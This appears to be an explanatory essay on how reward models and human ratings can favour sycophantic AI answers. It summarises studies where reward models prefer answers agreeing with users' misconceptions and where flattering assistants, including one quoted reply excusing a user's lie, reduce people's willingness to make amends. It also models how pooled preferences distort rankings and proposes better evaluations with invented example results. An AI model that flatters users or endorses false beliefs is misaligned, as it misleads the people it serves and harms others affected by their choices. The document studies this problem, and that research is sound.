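Sharma and colleagues compared people and a reward model on the same kind of choice. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One answer agreed convincingly, another corrected the user in a sentence or so, and a third corrected the user and explained why.

The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The short correction gave no details, so this result could equally reflect a preference for agreement or for fuller answers. The correction with an explanation is a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually scored it above the agreeing answer. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

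Ignorance could explain some of that 45%. The researchers ranked difficulty using Claude 2's ratings of how likely each misconception was to be true, so the hardest were those it came closest to rating as true. A reward model from the same developer may have had similar gaps in its knowledge. But ignorance can't explain all of it, because the same reward model selected truthful answers more often when the researchers put a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's promise to give them, before the conversation. It could evidently identify some truthful answers that it had not favoured before.

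Crowdworkers also preferred the explained correction in most cases, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not look anything up and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so those who chose the agreeing answer were probably persuaded by its argument. The researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096, so ordinary sycophantic answers may be less persuasive. Even so, people and the reward model were least reliable on the same difficult cases, where a developer would most want an independent check.

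### Liking advice and being helped by it

Ratings can also mislead when the rater is the one being flattered. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict they'd had with someone over eight rounds with an assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an assistant that took their side or one that didn't. The table combines the published results with figures from the earlier preprint, and gives the average for the sycophantic assistant relative to the other one.

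| What participants reported | Difference with the sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −10% |

A developer who collected only the first three measures would conclude that the sycophantic assistant was better. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in real disputes. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong, and in these cases the forum had decided that they were. Participants who read an answer taking their side felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends.

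One of these experiments also separated agreement from warmth. Each participant read an answer that was either supportive or critical, and either friendly or machine-like in tone. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, but it did affect their moral trust in the assistant and whether they would use it again. People's ratings of an assistant can therefore depend partly on its tone, even when only the content of its advice changes their judgement.

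Participants also seem not to have noticed the flattery. They described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as the other one. One possible reason, according to Stanford (2026), is that assistants rarely tell users outright that they are right. When a user asked about pretending to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, one model replied that the behaviour seemed to come from a "genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

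An important weakness of the experiments is that the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic assistant in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The table therefore compares an assistant that sided with people to one that sided against them. Some of the effect may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it, and a third, neutral assistant would have helped to show how much. Nobody knew who had really been at fault in the live conflicts, so people who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken. Participants also reported their intentions straight after the conversation, so the results don't show how many later apologised.

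These experiments didn't include a reward model, but we can estimate what one might learn from such ratings. The sycophantic assistant's answers scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The reported margin of error suggests that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings follow a normal curve, a random rating of the sycophantic assistant would beat a random rating of the other assistant about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.37. With β = 0.5, training on this gap would raise agreement from 20% of answers to about 34%. So even a modest difference in ratings could change an assistant's behaviour considerably, if labellers reacted as these participants did.

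### A ranking that nobody holds

People also disagree about which answers are good, so a reward model may match the labellers as a whole without matching any one of them. In an earlier example, two equal groups had opposite tastes, so the reward model appeared to favour neither taste.

Suppose labellers compare three ways of answering a mistaken user. The answer can agree, correct the user gently or correct the user bluntly.

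| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of labellers | Agreement | Gentle correction | Blunt correction |
| 45% of labellers | Gentle correction | Blunt correction | Agreement |
| Reward model trained on all of them | Gentle correction | Agreement | Blunt correction |

The reward model's order follows a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Gentle correction earns two points from 45% of labellers and one from the rest, an average of 1.45. Agreement averages 1.10 and blunt correction 0.45. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) showed that a reward model trained on the pooled preferences of hidden groups combines those preferences in much this way.

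When labellers compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give each answer any score, training adjusts the scores until the number of wins they predict for each answer equals the number it received. A higher score always predicts more wins, so the answers end up in order of total wins, which is the Borda order. In this example, gentle correction scores about 0.53 above agreement, and agreement scores about 0.99 above blunt correction.

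The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer gentle correction to agreement, when only 45% do. It scores gentle correction highest because everyone prefers it to blunt correction. If the developers had left blunt corrections out of the data, the same labellers would have produced a reward model that favours agreement. Whether a value hypothesis such as "the reward model prefers gentle correction to agreement" is true can thus depend on which other answers the labellers saw.

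This also complicates checks against human ratings. If a representative panel compared the answer the reward model scores highest with agreement, it would vote 55 to 45 for agreement, and a developer might conclude that the reward model had learned the labels badly. Reporting the votes by group would show that nearly half the panel considers agreement the worst of the three answers.

Movva and colleagues found that real groups of labellers disagree about refusals and jokes. Christian and colleagues compared reward models with a human ranking that pooled many visitors' choices, so a reward model that disagrees with the ranking might still closely match some of those visitors' choices.

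A single score per answer can't satisfy two users who ask the same question and want opposite things. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark of individual users' requirements, even the best reward model, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, reached only 75.94% in its best subject area. The reward models were normally given no information about the user, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the models beat chance because personal requirements partly overlap with what people want in general. Simply adding the user's history to the prompt made the models less accurate, because their training had not prepared them to use it.

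### First reactions or considered judgements

Approval is a favourable reaction at the time, and endorsement is a judgement that someone stands by after learning the relevant facts. Reward models usually learn from approval, for good reasons besides cost. People often know what they want from a conversation, and someone who has just had a quarrel may want comfort rather than a verdict. To measure endorsement, researchers have to decide which facts are relevant and how long people should reflect, which gives the researchers considerable influence over the result. Hindsight can also lead people to condemn advice that was sensible when they received it but happened to turn out badly.

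It is also unclear what standard an assistant should meet. *Science* published a letter about the paper from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right human comparison depends on whether people treat the assistant as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider, and that users often expect one system to be several of these. Any single human baseline is therefore imperfect. For example, in their comparison with the Reddit forum, eleven models sided with the user in 51% of the disputes. The forum's figure was 0% because the researchers had selected only disputes in which it sided against the user.

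But first reactions are poor evidence when they depend on a false belief or when someone else bears the harm. A user who is pleased to hear that Sydney is Australia's capital would probably stop being pleased after learning that it is Canberra. When a user asks about a quarrel, the other person can't rate the response. In a letter quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026), Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" that come from users. If that is right, collecting more reactions of the same kind would make the problem worse.

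For matters of taste, such as whether an answer uses a list or paragraphs, a first reaction is the best evidence available because there may be nothing further to learn. Informed judgement deserves more weight for factual claims and for advice that affects other people. The evidence should also match the hypothesis. Quick choices are the right test of whether a reward model has learned labellers' quick choices, but they can't show whether it favours answers that users would endorse.

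### Separating liking, accuracy and endorsement

A sound test would start by giving the reference model and the trained policy the same prompts. Researchers would recruit raters who had not contributed to the preference data and give half of them, chosen at random, a reliable statement of the relevant facts. Using separate groups is better than asking the same people twice, because people may defend their first answer. The table gives invented results for three policies.

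| What training changed | Raters without the facts who prefer the trained policy | Raters with the facts who prefer the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers became more accurate | 65% | 75% |
| Wrong answers became more convincing | 65% | 40% |
| Answers became warmer and no less accurate | 65% | 65% |

Raters without the facts can't tell the three policies apart. With 100 raters in each half, the drop from 65% to 40% would be nearly four times its standard error, so even a fairly small study would reveal the second policy.

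Each rater should also say separately how much they like the answer, whether it is accurate, and whether they would want an assistant to answer this way in general. A single quality rating lets each rater decide how to combine these, and would have hidden the contrast Ma and colleagues found between an answer's general quality and its fit to a particular user.

Researchers should report the results by group and need to plan for this when they recruit. If a group makes up 10% of 200 raters, a percentage based on its 20 members has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too imprecise to detect most differences. Recruiting 100 people from that group would reduce the error to about 5 points, and the researchers could reweight the answers when calculating an overall average.

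Both the people who asked for personal advice and onlookers should rate it, because only the advice-seekers have something to gain from flattery. Researchers could contact the advice-seekers again a month later to ask whether they had apologised and whether they still thought the advice was good. With permission, researchers could also ask the other person in the conflict.
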